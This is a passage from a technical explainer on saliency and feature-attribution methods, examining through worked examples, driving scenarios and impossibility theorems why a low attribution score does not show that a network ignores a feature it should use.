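# Can Saliency Methods Show What a Model Ignores but Should Attend To?

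## Saliency maps and what it means for a model to ignore something

A saliency map is a set of scores, one for each part of an input to a machine-learning model, meant to measure how much that part influenced one of the model's outputs. For images, it is usually a heatmap over the picture. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave an early method for deep image classifiers. Many other methods have followed, and the maps they produce are also called attribution maps or sensitivity maps. Most people look at the bright areas of a map to see which parts of the picture drove a decision. It is harder to use the dark areas to find something the model should have used but didn't.

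*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two neural networks that use camera images to decide when a car should brake, both trained on recordings of a human driver. The first network's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the driver closely by braking only when the light is already on, but it drives badly on the road. The second network has the same design, but a mask covers the dashboard in its images, and it drives well. In the paper's drawing of a scene with a pedestrian in the road, the first network relies on the light and the second relies on the pedestrian.

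This is a thought experiment, not a measurement of two real networks, but it has become a stock example. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still calls it a classic and explains that the hazard on the road both makes the driver brake and switches on the light.

In the example, the model is the trained network, a fixed function from images to outputs. A feature is any part or property of the input, such as a single pixel, the patch of image that contains the light, or the pedestrian. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible action, such as "brake" or "keep going". A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probability of braking can therefore rise merely because the logit for "keep going" fell. For this reason, Simonyan and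 colleagues used logits rather than probabilities when they synthesized images typical of a class. They also defined their saliency map on the logit.

Each saliency map is computed for one input and one output. The map for "brake" in this frame is separate from the map for "keep going" in the same frame, and from the map for "brake" a tenth of a second later.

### How the main methods compute a score

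Below, *S(x)* is the brake logit for an image *x*, and *x_i* is the value of one pixel. The methods differ mainly in what they compare. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* usefully divides them into those that measure the effect of a small change to a pixel and those that compare the whole image with a reference image.

The input gradient is the simplest method. One runs the image through the network and then uses backpropagation, as in training, to compute how the brake logit responds to each pixel. This gives, for every pixel, the rate ∂S/∂x_i at which the logit changes when that pixel changes slightly. A colour pixel has three such rates, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in magnitude. They justified the method by arguing that the network is roughly linear close to the given image, *S(x) ≈ w·x + b*, with the gradient supplying the weights *w*. The input gradient therefore compares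 the image only with nearly identical images. Taking magnitudes also discards the sign, so a pixel that pushes towards braking looks the same as one that pushes against it.

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, *x_i* · ∂S/∂x_i. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference this makes with two investments whose total value in ten years is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000, which reverses the ranking. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in a feature, while the product estimates how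 much of the output came from the feature, compared with setting it to zero. In a linear model this estimate is exact. In a deep network it is extrapolated from the slope at one point and can be poor.

Integrated Gradients replaces that single slope with an average. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline *x′*, a reference input that stands for the absence of everything, often a black image. They then take the images along the straight line from the baseline to the actual image, which amounts to fading the road scene in from black, compute the gradient at each step, average, and multiply by how far the pixel has moved:

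$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual image. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. The scores add up to *S(x) − S(x′)*, the output minus the baseline output, a property called completeness. If the brake logit is 4 for the road scene and 0 for the black image, then the scores for the pedestrian, the light, the road surface and everything else add up to 4, though some of them may be negative. The scores are always relative to the baseline, so a different baseline gives a different map. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists alternatives including blurred images, random pixels, white images and averages over many baselines, each with advantages and disadvantages.

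Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. Add the features one at a time in some order, note how much the output changes when feature *i* joins, and average that change over all possible orders. With *n* features in the set *N*, and *v(T)* for the output when only the features in *T* are known, this gives

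$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

*v(T)* is hard to compute because most networks cannot run with pixels missing from their input. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output given the known features, which in practice means filling in the missing features with values from other data. The number of subsets also doubles with each added feature, and even a 100-by-100 image has 10,000 pixels, so applying the method to images requires sampling subsets and often scoring whole regions instead of individual pixels.

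Shapley scores are complete in the same sense as Integrated Gradients, but the two methods can give different answers about whether a feature mattered at all. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two numbers. Both numbers are 0 in the baseline, and they are 1 and 3 in the input. The first number is always the smaller along the straight path from the baseline, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in output to it and none to the second. Shapley values attribute half to each, because the output stays at 0 until both numbers have changed, whichever changes first. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

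Grad-CAM works inside the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of small grids called feature maps, each responding where some pattern occurs. The method takes the last such layer. For each grid *A^k* it computes the gradient of the logit with respect to every cell and averages these into one weight. It then adds up the grids with those weights and sets everything negative to zero (the ReLU function):

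$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

*Z* is the number of cells. Finally, one stretches the result over the picture. The calculation resembles gradient times input, but uses the network's internal activity in place of the pixels. This matters for omissions in two ways. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, so a distant pedestrian may fill less than one cell. The map also shows only positive influence on the chosen class, so a region that counts against braking and a region that has no effect both come out blank.

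Masking methods do what the others approximate: they change the picture and run the network again. Plain occlusion covers one patch and records *S(x)* minus the logit for the covered image. RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covers many random parts at once and needs no access to the network's interior. Its score is an average of the masks, each weighted by the model's confidence in the class when only the unmasked parts are visible:

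$$R(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p(x\odot M_k)\,M_k$$

Here *p* is the softmax probability, *M_k* is a mask with ones where the image stays visible, and *N* is the number of masks. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used 4,000 masks on an 8-by-8 grid. Under this formula, a pixel with no influence scores about the average confidence times the share of masks that leave it visible, rather than zero, so a low score on such a map is low only relative to the rest of the image.

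Another variant, in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), searches for the smallest mask that stops the network from recognizing the object.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 methods, including Shapley values, are variations on simulating the removal of features. Each method specifies how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to observe, and how to summarise the results as a score per feature. The first choice is the easiest to overlook. For example, covering the pedestrian with a grey square produces an image of a road with a grey square on it, which differs from an image of an empty road.

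### The two halves of an omission

An omission is a feature that the task requires the model to use but that the model uses too little or not at all. Calling a feature an omission therefore makes both a factual claim about how much the model's output depends on it and a normative claim about how much the output should depend on it.

The factual half is about the network, and an experiment can in principle settle it by removing the pedestrian from the scene, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the brake logit changes. Researchers call this dependence sensitivity. Its scope matters because a saliency map covers only one frame, and a network might respond to pedestrians by day but not at night. Its output would then depend on pedestrians in general, but not in the frame that matters.

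Saliency methods can give limited evidence about what a model ignores. Sundararajan and colleagues take it as an axiom that if the function a network computes does not depend on a variable at all, that variable must score zero. But a variable can also score zero when the function does depend on it.

No saliency method can show what a model should attend to. Suppose the map for "brake" is dark over a pedestrian and equally dark over a billboard. The network may be treating both in exactly the same way, but this is a lethal fault only in the pedestrian's case, because the network is meant to brake for pedestrians and not for billboards. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) write in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that tasks "are always defined by humans" and are not inherent to the data. They distinguish causal cues, such as the body of a car when the task is to recognize cars, from spurious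 cues, such as the highway behind it, which predict the label in the training data but are not what the task is about. They add that inputs and labels alone may not be enough to identify the right cue. In the brake light example, the recordings fit the rule "brake when the light is on" about as well as they fit "brake for pedestrians".

To call a dark region an omission, somebody needs a reference map, meaning a statement, made independently of the model, of which parts of the input should matter. The caption to de Haan and colleagues' drawing says that the second network "correctly attends to the pedestrian", and no heatmap could have shown that this was correct. A reference map can draw on experiment as well as opinion. De Haan and colleagues point out that if one could switch the light on and off at will and watch the human driver, it would become clear that the light has no effect on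 the driver's braking. But a standard based on the driver still comes from outside the model, and it assumes that the driver's habits are the right ones to copy.

### Where the information can be lost

A car may fail to brake for a person stepping into the road because information about the person was lost at one of several points, and a saliency map looks different for each. The information may never reach the model, or it may reach the model but leave no trace in its internal activity. It may leave a trace that the output does not use, or the output may use it but other evidence may outweigh it. Or the model may produce the right output, and later software may drop it.

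In the first case, a saliency method has nothing to score. *PRIMA* (2024), a driving planner built around a vision-language model, produced a collision of this kind while turning left. The system considered only what lay within a preset range of 30 metres, and a fast oncoming car was 33.46 metres away. The planner accelerated into the turn, and by its next decision it had no room left to avoid the crash. The sensors may well have picked up the car, but the part of the system that chose the action had no more information about it than if they had missed it. A saliency map of that part's inputs could not have had a dark patch where the car was, because the car was not in those inputs.

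Sometimes a model fails to represent a feature that is in its input. *FlowR2A* (2026) reports one failure in which its driving planner collided with a vehicle that came into view partway through the manoeuvre and that the perception encoder, which turns sensor data into internal activity, had missed. If the encoder's output contains no trace of a feature, later parts of the model cannot depend on it.

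A feature can also be present in a network's internal activity without being used. To find out what a network represents, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from that activity. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) found that, in language models, a probe's success does not show that the network uses the property. It tested for use by erasing from the activity whatever the probe could detect, running the rest of the network, and checking whether the output changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this test assumes one can remove a property without damaging anything else.

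The same gap exists in models that process images. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) studied three models that answer questions about pictures. In a third of the art-style questions in one benchmark, the correct visual information was present inside the language model but did not reach the answer.

If a network fails to detect a pedestrian, or detects the pedestrian but doesn't use that information, the pedestrian has no effect on its output. Saliency scores that depend only on the relation between input and output, such as the input gradient and Integrated Gradients, cannot tell these two failures apart. The difference matters for fixing the network, because the first failure calls for better perception and the second for making the network use information it already has.

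A model can also use a piece of evidence that other evidence then outweighs. Suppose the pedestrian adds 2 to the brake logit, while a green light and a clear lane together subtract 3, so the car keeps going. A saliency map that keeps signs would show the pedestrian as a positive region and the green light as a negative one. Ancona and colleagues note that such maps usually use red for what raises the output and blue for what suppresses it. Strictly, the network has not ignored the pedestrian. Whether it has given the pedestrian enough weight is again a normative question, and most people would say that a green light should not outweigh a person in the road.

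Finally, the network may detect an object and the rest of the system may lose the detection. Driving software commonly passes detections to a tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, and then to a planner. In the safety case that *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through, the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) produced a similar loss in simulation with the driving software Apollo. Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path around them, but then failed to detect them for a few frames and made a new plan as if the road were clear. By the time it detected them again, it was too late to stop. A saliency map for one of the frames with a successful detection would not explain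 the collision, even if the map looked perfect.

Later software can discard good decisions as well as objects. *FlowR2A* generates 60 candidate plans for each scene and then ranks them. In some scenes, the ranking step chose one of the few plans that failed, even though most were feasible.

A model can also treat the absence of a feature as evidence. For example, the logit for "keep going" may be high partly because no pedestrian is there. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) calls this an encoded absence. It is easy to confuse with an omission because the model uses the feature, but a saliency map for an empty road has no pedestrian to highlight.

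## Why a low score does not show that a feature is ignored

A feature can strongly affect a network's output and still get a saliency score of zero. How this happens depends on the method, and the simplest cases are small enough to check by hand.

### Saturation and redundancy

Suppose a network brakes when the dashboard light is on, when a pedestrian is in the road, or both. Write *x_1* for the light and *x_2* for the pedestrian, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and let the brake logit be

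$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$$

In a frame with both the pedestrian and the light, the output is at its maximum of 1. Lowering *x_2* from 1 to 0.99 takes the sum from 2 to 1.99, which leaves the output at 1. The input gradient for the pedestrian is therefore zero, and so is gradient times input. The same holds for the light. Occluding one feature at a time also gives zero for both, because either feature alone keeps the output at 1. The pedestrian therefore scores zero on all three methods, even though the network would brake for the pedestrian alone.

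*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network that computes this function to argue for scores that compare the input with a reference input. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both do this, and with a baseline of zero they give each feature 0.5. Integrated Gradients increases both features together from 0 to 1 and averages the slope for each. Their sum reaches 1 halfway along, so each slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, which averages to 0.5. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. The first feature added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each feature averages 0.5.

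This example combines two problems, saturation and redundancy. The output is saturated when it has flattened out at the current input, so small changes have no effect. A feature is redundant when another feature is enough to keep the output where it is. Saturation can occur without redundancy. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 its gradient is zero, but masking *x* drops the output from 1 to 0. Masking can therefore reveal a feature's effect despite saturation, but if two features are redundant, both must be masked at once.

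To find omissions, a method must distinguish *f* from a network that really does ignore pedestrians, such as *g* = min(1, 2*x_1*). In the same frame, the gradient of *g* is zero for both the light and the pedestrian, as it is for *f*, and occluding the pedestrian changes neither network's output. So neither gradients nor occlusion can tell a network that would stop for a pedestrian from one that never would. Integrated Gradients can, because it gives the pedestrian 0.5 in *f* and 0 in *g*.

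Saturation is common in real networks too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examined Inception V4, a network that classifies more than 80% of ImageNet photographs correctly. As a photograph faded in from black, the network's output for the correct class rose early, then levelled off and was barely changing by the time the full photograph was visible. So gradients at the full photograph can be small even for the object that made the output rise.

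### Contributions that cancel

Integrated Gradients gets round saturation by adding up slopes along a path, but slopes of opposite sign can cancel. Let *x* be the brightness of a patch, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and suppose that a network responds most strongly to mid-grey clothing:

$$f(x)=4x(1-x)$$

The output is 0 for black, 1 for mid-grey and 0 again for white. Take a white patch, *x* = 1, and a black baseline. There is only one feature, so completeness requires its score to equal the whole difference in output, *f*(1) − *f*(0) = 0. The integral agrees:

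$$(1-0)\int_0^1 (4-8\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0$$

The slopes are positive in the first half of the path and negative in the second, and they cancel exactly. But the slope at *x* = 1 is −4, and darkening the patch from 1 to 0.9 raises the output from 0 to 0.36. Here the input gradient correctly shows that the output is sensitive to the patch, while Integrated Gradients, which did better in the previous example, gives the patch a score of zero. A finer approximation of the integral would not help, because every complete method must return zero with this baseline, whereas a mid-grey baseline would give −1.

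Shapley values can cancel in a similar way across orders. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, construct a family of two-feature models that show how. SHAP is the name of Lundberg and Lee's method and of the popular software for it. One member of the family has these outputs:

| *x_1* | *x_2* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
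| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), and a feature whose value is unknown is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With nothing known, the expected output is 0.75. Learning *x_1* first raises it to 1, so *x_1* contributes +0.25. Learning *x_2* first raises it to 1.25, and learning *x_1* then lowers it to 1, so *x_1* contributes −0.25. The score for *x_1* is the average of its two contributions, which is zero, while *x_2* scores 0.25. Yet at (1, 1), changing *x_1* alone moves the output from 1 to 1.5, and changing *x_2* alone does nothing.

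Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a three-feature decision tree where the same problem occurs. The only feature that can change the prediction by itself scores zero. The score of largest magnitude, −0.5, goes to a feature that can't change the prediction while the zero-scoring feature keeps its value. The 2024 paper proves that the problem occurs not only in abrupt models like these tables and trees, but also in models whose output can change only at a limited rate and in arbitrarily smooth models.

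Létoffé and his co-authors conclude that SHAP scores are flawed, and they propose replacing the expected output in the formula with a quantity based on logic. A narrower conclusion seems safer. The second feature in the table matters when the first is 0, and Shapley values average over such cases, so its score of 0.25 is reasonable as an average. Reading the zero for *x_1* as "no effect" is harder to defend. These constructions show that cancellation can happen, but not how often it happens in trained networks.

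### Black pixels and black baselines

Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the input's difference from the baseline, so a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline, no matter how the network uses it. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Inception V4 correctly recognizes a killer whale, but the saliency map does not highlight the black parts of the animal. The article also gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, who would be dying, yet against a baseline of zeros this feature would contribute nothing to the predicted risk.

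The feature that a baseline hides is sometimes the one that matters most. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for photographs of skin because the lesion would score close to zero, even though black is a strong sign of melanoma.

Ancona and colleagues point out that a baseline value has to be a possible input value. As a result, a black pixel that represents missing information is identical to one that shows part of a black object.

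Suppose that in a night-driving image, brightness runs from 0 to 1, the pixels of a pedestrian in dark clothing have a value of 0.05, and those of a lane marking in the headlights have a value of 0.9. If the average slopes are equal, each pixel of the marking scores 18 times as high as each pixel of the pedestrian. Completeness does not correct this. The scores still add up to the full difference in output, but most of the credit for detecting a dark silhouette goes to the brighter road around it. The saliency map is therefore likely to be dark over the pedestrian even if the network has detected them.

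This result is calculated from the formula, not measured on a driving system, but the effect also appears in saliency maps of ordinary photographs. In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020), maps made with a black baseline mostly failed to highlight objects with dark pixels.

Several other methods have the same limitation. Ancona and colleagues and Shrikumar and colleagues both note that gradient times input uses zero as an implicit baseline. Covering a black coat with a black patch does not change the picture, so occlusion gives the coat a score of zero. RISE has the same difficulty if its masks turn pixels black. The plain input gradient has no baseline, so it avoids this particular problem.

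A baseline of another colour hides objects of that colour instead, so a white baseline hides a white van. If software subtracts the average from each input value before the network receives it, a baseline of zeros represents an average grey picture and can hide objects the colour of the road. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that zero is still the default in many implementations and calls it "often pathological". Another objection in the paper is that much of the path from a zero baseline can pass through inputs unlike any in the training data, where training has done nothing to make the slopes sensible.

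*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several alternative baselines. One sets each pixel to the value furthest from its actual value, but the resulting image carries a lot of information about the original and no longer represents absence. A blurred copy gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours. Random noise will match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many baselines reduces that last problem, and *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) does this with baselines drawn from the dataset, a method called expected gradients. No single pixel value then has to score zero. But if a network were trained only on night scenes, most of those baselines would also be dark, and a dark pedestrian's score would rise much less.

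### The impossibility theorem

The failures described so far are individual examples, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no method in a large group can avoid them all.

They set the problem up as a statistical test. A user picks one feature of one input and asks how the output behaves as that feature varies within a distance δ of its current value, with everything else fixed. The user chooses between two answers, for example "the output stays the same" and "the output changes", using only the saliency scores. Any decision rule is allowed, including a random one. Two rates measure how good the rule is. The true negative rate is the probability of answering "stays the same" when that is correct, and the true positive rate is the probability of answering "changes" when that is correct. Each rate is the worst case over the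 class of models under study.

A user who ignores the scores and always answers "changes" has a true negative rate of 0 and a true positive rate of 1. A fair coin gives 0.5 and 0.5. Guessing always gives a sum of 1, and the theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear method can do better:

$$\text{true negative rate}+\text{true positive rate}\;\le\;1$$

Completeness here means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its baseline output, or minus the average baseline output if the baseline is a distribution of inputs. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

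The proof assumes that the feature can take values outside the range in question and that the baseline has some probability of falling there. A black image usually does fall outside the range, since it is far from most photographs. The proof also assumes that the class of models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside the range and consist of two straight pieces outside it. Large enough ReLU networks can represent such functions exactly.

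The idea of the proof is that the score depends on what the model does at the baseline, while the question is about what it does near the input. Take a feature whose value is 1, a baseline of 0 and a range from 0.8 to 1.2, and consider three models of this feature alone:

- Model A outputs 3 everywhere.
- Model B outputs 3 at the input and at the baseline, but inside the range its output climbs from 2 to 4.
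- Model C outputs 3 throughout the range but 0 at the baseline.

With one feature, completeness makes the score equal to the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Models A and B both score zero, though A ignores the feature and B responds strongly to it. Model C scores 3, though it behaves exactly like A within the range. In general, for any behaviour near the input and any score, one can change the function outside the range until the baseline output produces that score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that uncountably many models fit any such combination of behaviour and score.

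They ask whether a feature matters in order to find spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that the model ought to disregard. The same question applies when searching for omissions, but about a feature that the model ought to use. They also give an example of practical importance, a 2021 analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival results. The theorem shows that the scores could not guarantee this conclusion, not that the conclusion was false.

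### How far the theorem reaches

A worst-case result over all models in a rich class may have little bearing on the networks that training produces. For linear models, most methods are exactly right. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study the average case in a very simple family of models, *f*(*x*) = *a·xⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. The input is 1, and the average of *xⁿ* over the baseline lies between 0.5 and 1. For any complete and linear method, the score and the slope then have opposite signs in between a quarter and a half of the models.

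They also ran experiments on eight datasets. On the five tabular datasets, small networks reached average test accuracies of 100% for wine origins, 80% for credit approvals, 99% for chess outcomes and 85% for protein locations in *E. coli*, and a mean squared error of 4.5 for the ages of abalone. On the three image datasets, convolutional networks reached accuracies of 99% for handwritten digits (MNIST), 90% for clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and 80% for small photographs (CIFAR-10).

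For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks from different random seeds and computed scores for 20 test examples. To find the correct answers, they varied a feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They then used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the feature mattered, which they defined as moving the output more than 80% of comparable variations did. They tried 40 cut-offs for the scores and plotted true positives against false positives.

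SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. On the tabular data, three methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better: the gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input; and LIME, which fits a linear model to the model's outputs for such copies. On the images, every method performed close to chance.

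The image results are weaker evidence about pedestrians than they look. Each feature was one pixel, and the researchers tested a sample of ten pixels at a time. Changing one pixel by 10% usually has a tiny effect on an image classifier, so the task was to rank tiny effects. For images, they also approximated SHAP by covering groups of pixels, which measures something different from changing one pixel. A score summed over a whole object may be more informative. The results for tabular data have neither problem, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients did badly there too.

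The theorem has an exception for gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, over a small enough range, a rule based on the gradient can perfectly separate models whose output barely changes from those whose output changes faster than a given rate. This follows almost directly from the definition of a gradient, but complete and linear methods fail even over such a small range because the baseline still affects their scores.

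The theorem also does not cover questions about setting the feature to its baseline value, because the baseline then lies inside the range and the first assumption fails. For these questions, completeness makes the score exactly right if there is only one feature, but the score can be wrong if there are several. In the example of the smaller of two numbers, Integrated Gradients gives the larger number a score of zero, although setting that number to its baseline of 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

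Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, reply that completeness and linearity limit performance on some tasks but not all. Their method has both properties, and it beat nine configurations of existing methods on three image classifiers in a deletion test. Such a test removes pixels from the highest score to the lowest and measures how quickly the network loses confidence in the class. This is a fair defence of saliency maps in general, but a deletion test mainly checks whether a map ranks the right pixels highest. It gives much less assurance about the lowest-ranked pixels, which are the ones that matter in a search for omissions. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest repeatedly changing the feature and rerunning the model.

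### Correlated features and retraining

A low score can also be accurate for one network but not for another. The brake light and the pedestrian often occur together in the driving recordings, so training can produce a network that relies mostly on the brake light or one that relies mostly on the pedestrian.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) turns this into a theorem about ranking features by importance. It proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two trained models put the same pair of features in opposite orders. A faithful ranking places one feature above another whenever the model's scores do. A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, and this sense of "complete" is unrelated to scores adding up.

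Suppose one model scores the light higher than the pedestrian and another does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one of them first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models. The proof assistant Lean has checked this four-line proof.

The result is also close to a restatement of its premise, since "stable" means that the ranking cannot depend on the model at all. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that training produces models with opposite rankings. The paper derives this for features that play perfectly symmetrical roles in the data and for training procedures that treat them alike. One step, that two such features almost never get exactly equal scores, has a proof that the paper describes as informal. For neural networks, the result holds only if training makes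 one feature in each correlated group dominant. The headline figure, that rankings can flip in up to 50% of retrainings, also applies to interchangeable features. A pedestrian and a dashboard light are not interchangeable, and if one predicts braking better than the other, training may favour it every time.

The paper's numerical predictions are rough as well. For boosted trees, a common type of model for tables of data, one formula implies that when two features have a correlation of 0.95, the leading one gets 10.26 times as much credit as the other. In the paper's own runs, which counted how often the trees split on each feature, the ratio was between 1.32 and 2.62, depending on tree depth. The paper also wrongly states that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist; Integrated Gradients has both.

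The observations are more useful than the theorem. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and on a breast cancer dataset one pair of features swapped places 48% of the time. The rankings are based on importance averaged over a whole dataset, so they don't directly measure how much the saliency map for one image would change.

*Signal or noise?* comes closer to that. It compared maps for neural networks that classify electrocardiograms, trained on the same data from different random seeds. All the networks performed well, but their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Even for recognizing a normal heart rhythm, where only a few parts of the signal should matter, the correlation was 0.57. The study treats this as a failure of consistency, on the grounds that equivalent networks should have equivalent maps. But that principle applies to networks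 that give the same output for every possible input, which high accuracy does not guarantee. The disagreement may come partly from noise in the maps and partly from real differences in what the networks use.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores of at least 25 separately trained models, which brings the rate of flips below 1%, and accepting ties. This is a sensible way to learn about a training procedure or a dataset, but it does not help find an omission in a particular car, which runs one network. If that network ignores pedestrians, averaging its scores with those of 24 networks that don't will hide the omission. A check for omissions therefore holds for only one trained version and must be repeated after retraining.

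Correlation can also hide that a single network ignores a feature when Shapley values use the expected output given the known features, as in Lundberg and Lee's definition. Suppose the light and the pedestrian always occur together, each in half of the frames, and the brake logit equals *x_1*, the light. With nothing known, the expected output is 0.5. Learning that a pedestrian is present raises it to 1, because the light must then be on. In a frame with both, the light and the pedestrian each score 0.25, although the network ignores pedestrians. The common practice of filling in unknown values independently of the known ones gives the light 0.5 and the pedestrian 0, which correctly shows that this network ignores pedestrians.

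### What a zero score does establish

A dark patch in a saliency map can contain nonzero scores. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* caps its scores at the 99th percentile because a few extreme pixels can otherwise make everything else look black. Small scores can also add up. If a pedestrian covers 2,000 pixels and each scores 0.001, together they contribute 2 to the brake logit, which is half of a logit of 4. For a complete method, one should therefore sum the scores over the object before calling them low.

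If the score really is zero, what follows depends on the method:

| Method | What a zero establishes, for this image and this output | How a feature that the network uses can still score zero |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | A very small change to this pixel alone has no effect, to a first approximation | Saturation |
| Gradient times input | Either the slope is zero or the pixel's value is zero | Saturation; a pixel value of zero |
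| Integrated Gradients | If the pixel differs from the baseline, its slopes along the path average to zero; if it equals the baseline, nothing | Cancellation; baseline blindness; a path that misses the feature's effect |
| Shapley values | The feature's average contribution is zero, given the chosen way of filling in missing features | Cancellation between orders |
| Grad-CAM | This cell has no net positive influence in the method's estimate | Evidence against the class; saturation |
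| Occlusion | Covering this patch with this filling does not change the logit | Redundancy; a filling that resembles the patch |
| RISE, at the score expected of an irrelevant pixel | Showing the pixel makes no average difference to the network's confidence | Cancellation between masks; black masks over black objects |

The entry for occlusion is the most solid because it comes from actually changing the picture and observing the result. Inspecting the individual terms before averaging them strengthens the entries for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. If no two slopes along the path have opposite signs, they cannot cancel, so an average of zero means that every slope is zero.

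Several saliency methods can all give a feature a score of zero even when the model's output depends on it. Consider *f*(*x*) = 16*x*²(1 − *x*)² at *x* = 1, with a baseline of 0. The output is 0 at both points and the slope at *x* = 1 is zero, so the input gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give exactly zero. The output still depends on *x*, since it is 1 at *x* = 0.5.

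## Tests that randomize the model or its labels

In a search for omissions, a dark patch over something the network uses is a false alarm. It is more dangerous for a map to be bright over a pedestrian who has no effect on the network's decision, because anyone checking the map will conclude that the network took the pedestrian into account. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any network, would make this error constantly because it outlines any pedestrian who stands out from the background.

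*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests of whether a saliency method's maps depend on what a network has learned. Both compare maps of the same image for two networks with the same architecture, only one of which has learned the task. If the maps look alike, we can infer little from them about what the trained network learned.

### Randomizing the weights

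In the first test, the researchers compute a saliency map for the trained network, replace the last layer's weights with random numbers, and compute the map again for the same image. They repeat this for each earlier layer, keeping the later ones randomized, until no learned weights remain. In a variant, they randomize only one layer at a time and leave the others as trained.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, randomizing it in 17 steps. They also ran it on two smaller networks, one convolutional and one not, each trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures.

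They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways: rank correlation between the scores with their signs, rank correlation without the signs, SSIM (a standard index of how alike two images look), and a comparison of the directions of the edges in the two maps. As a calibration, they compared real maps with pure noise, and all four measures came out within 0.005 of zero.

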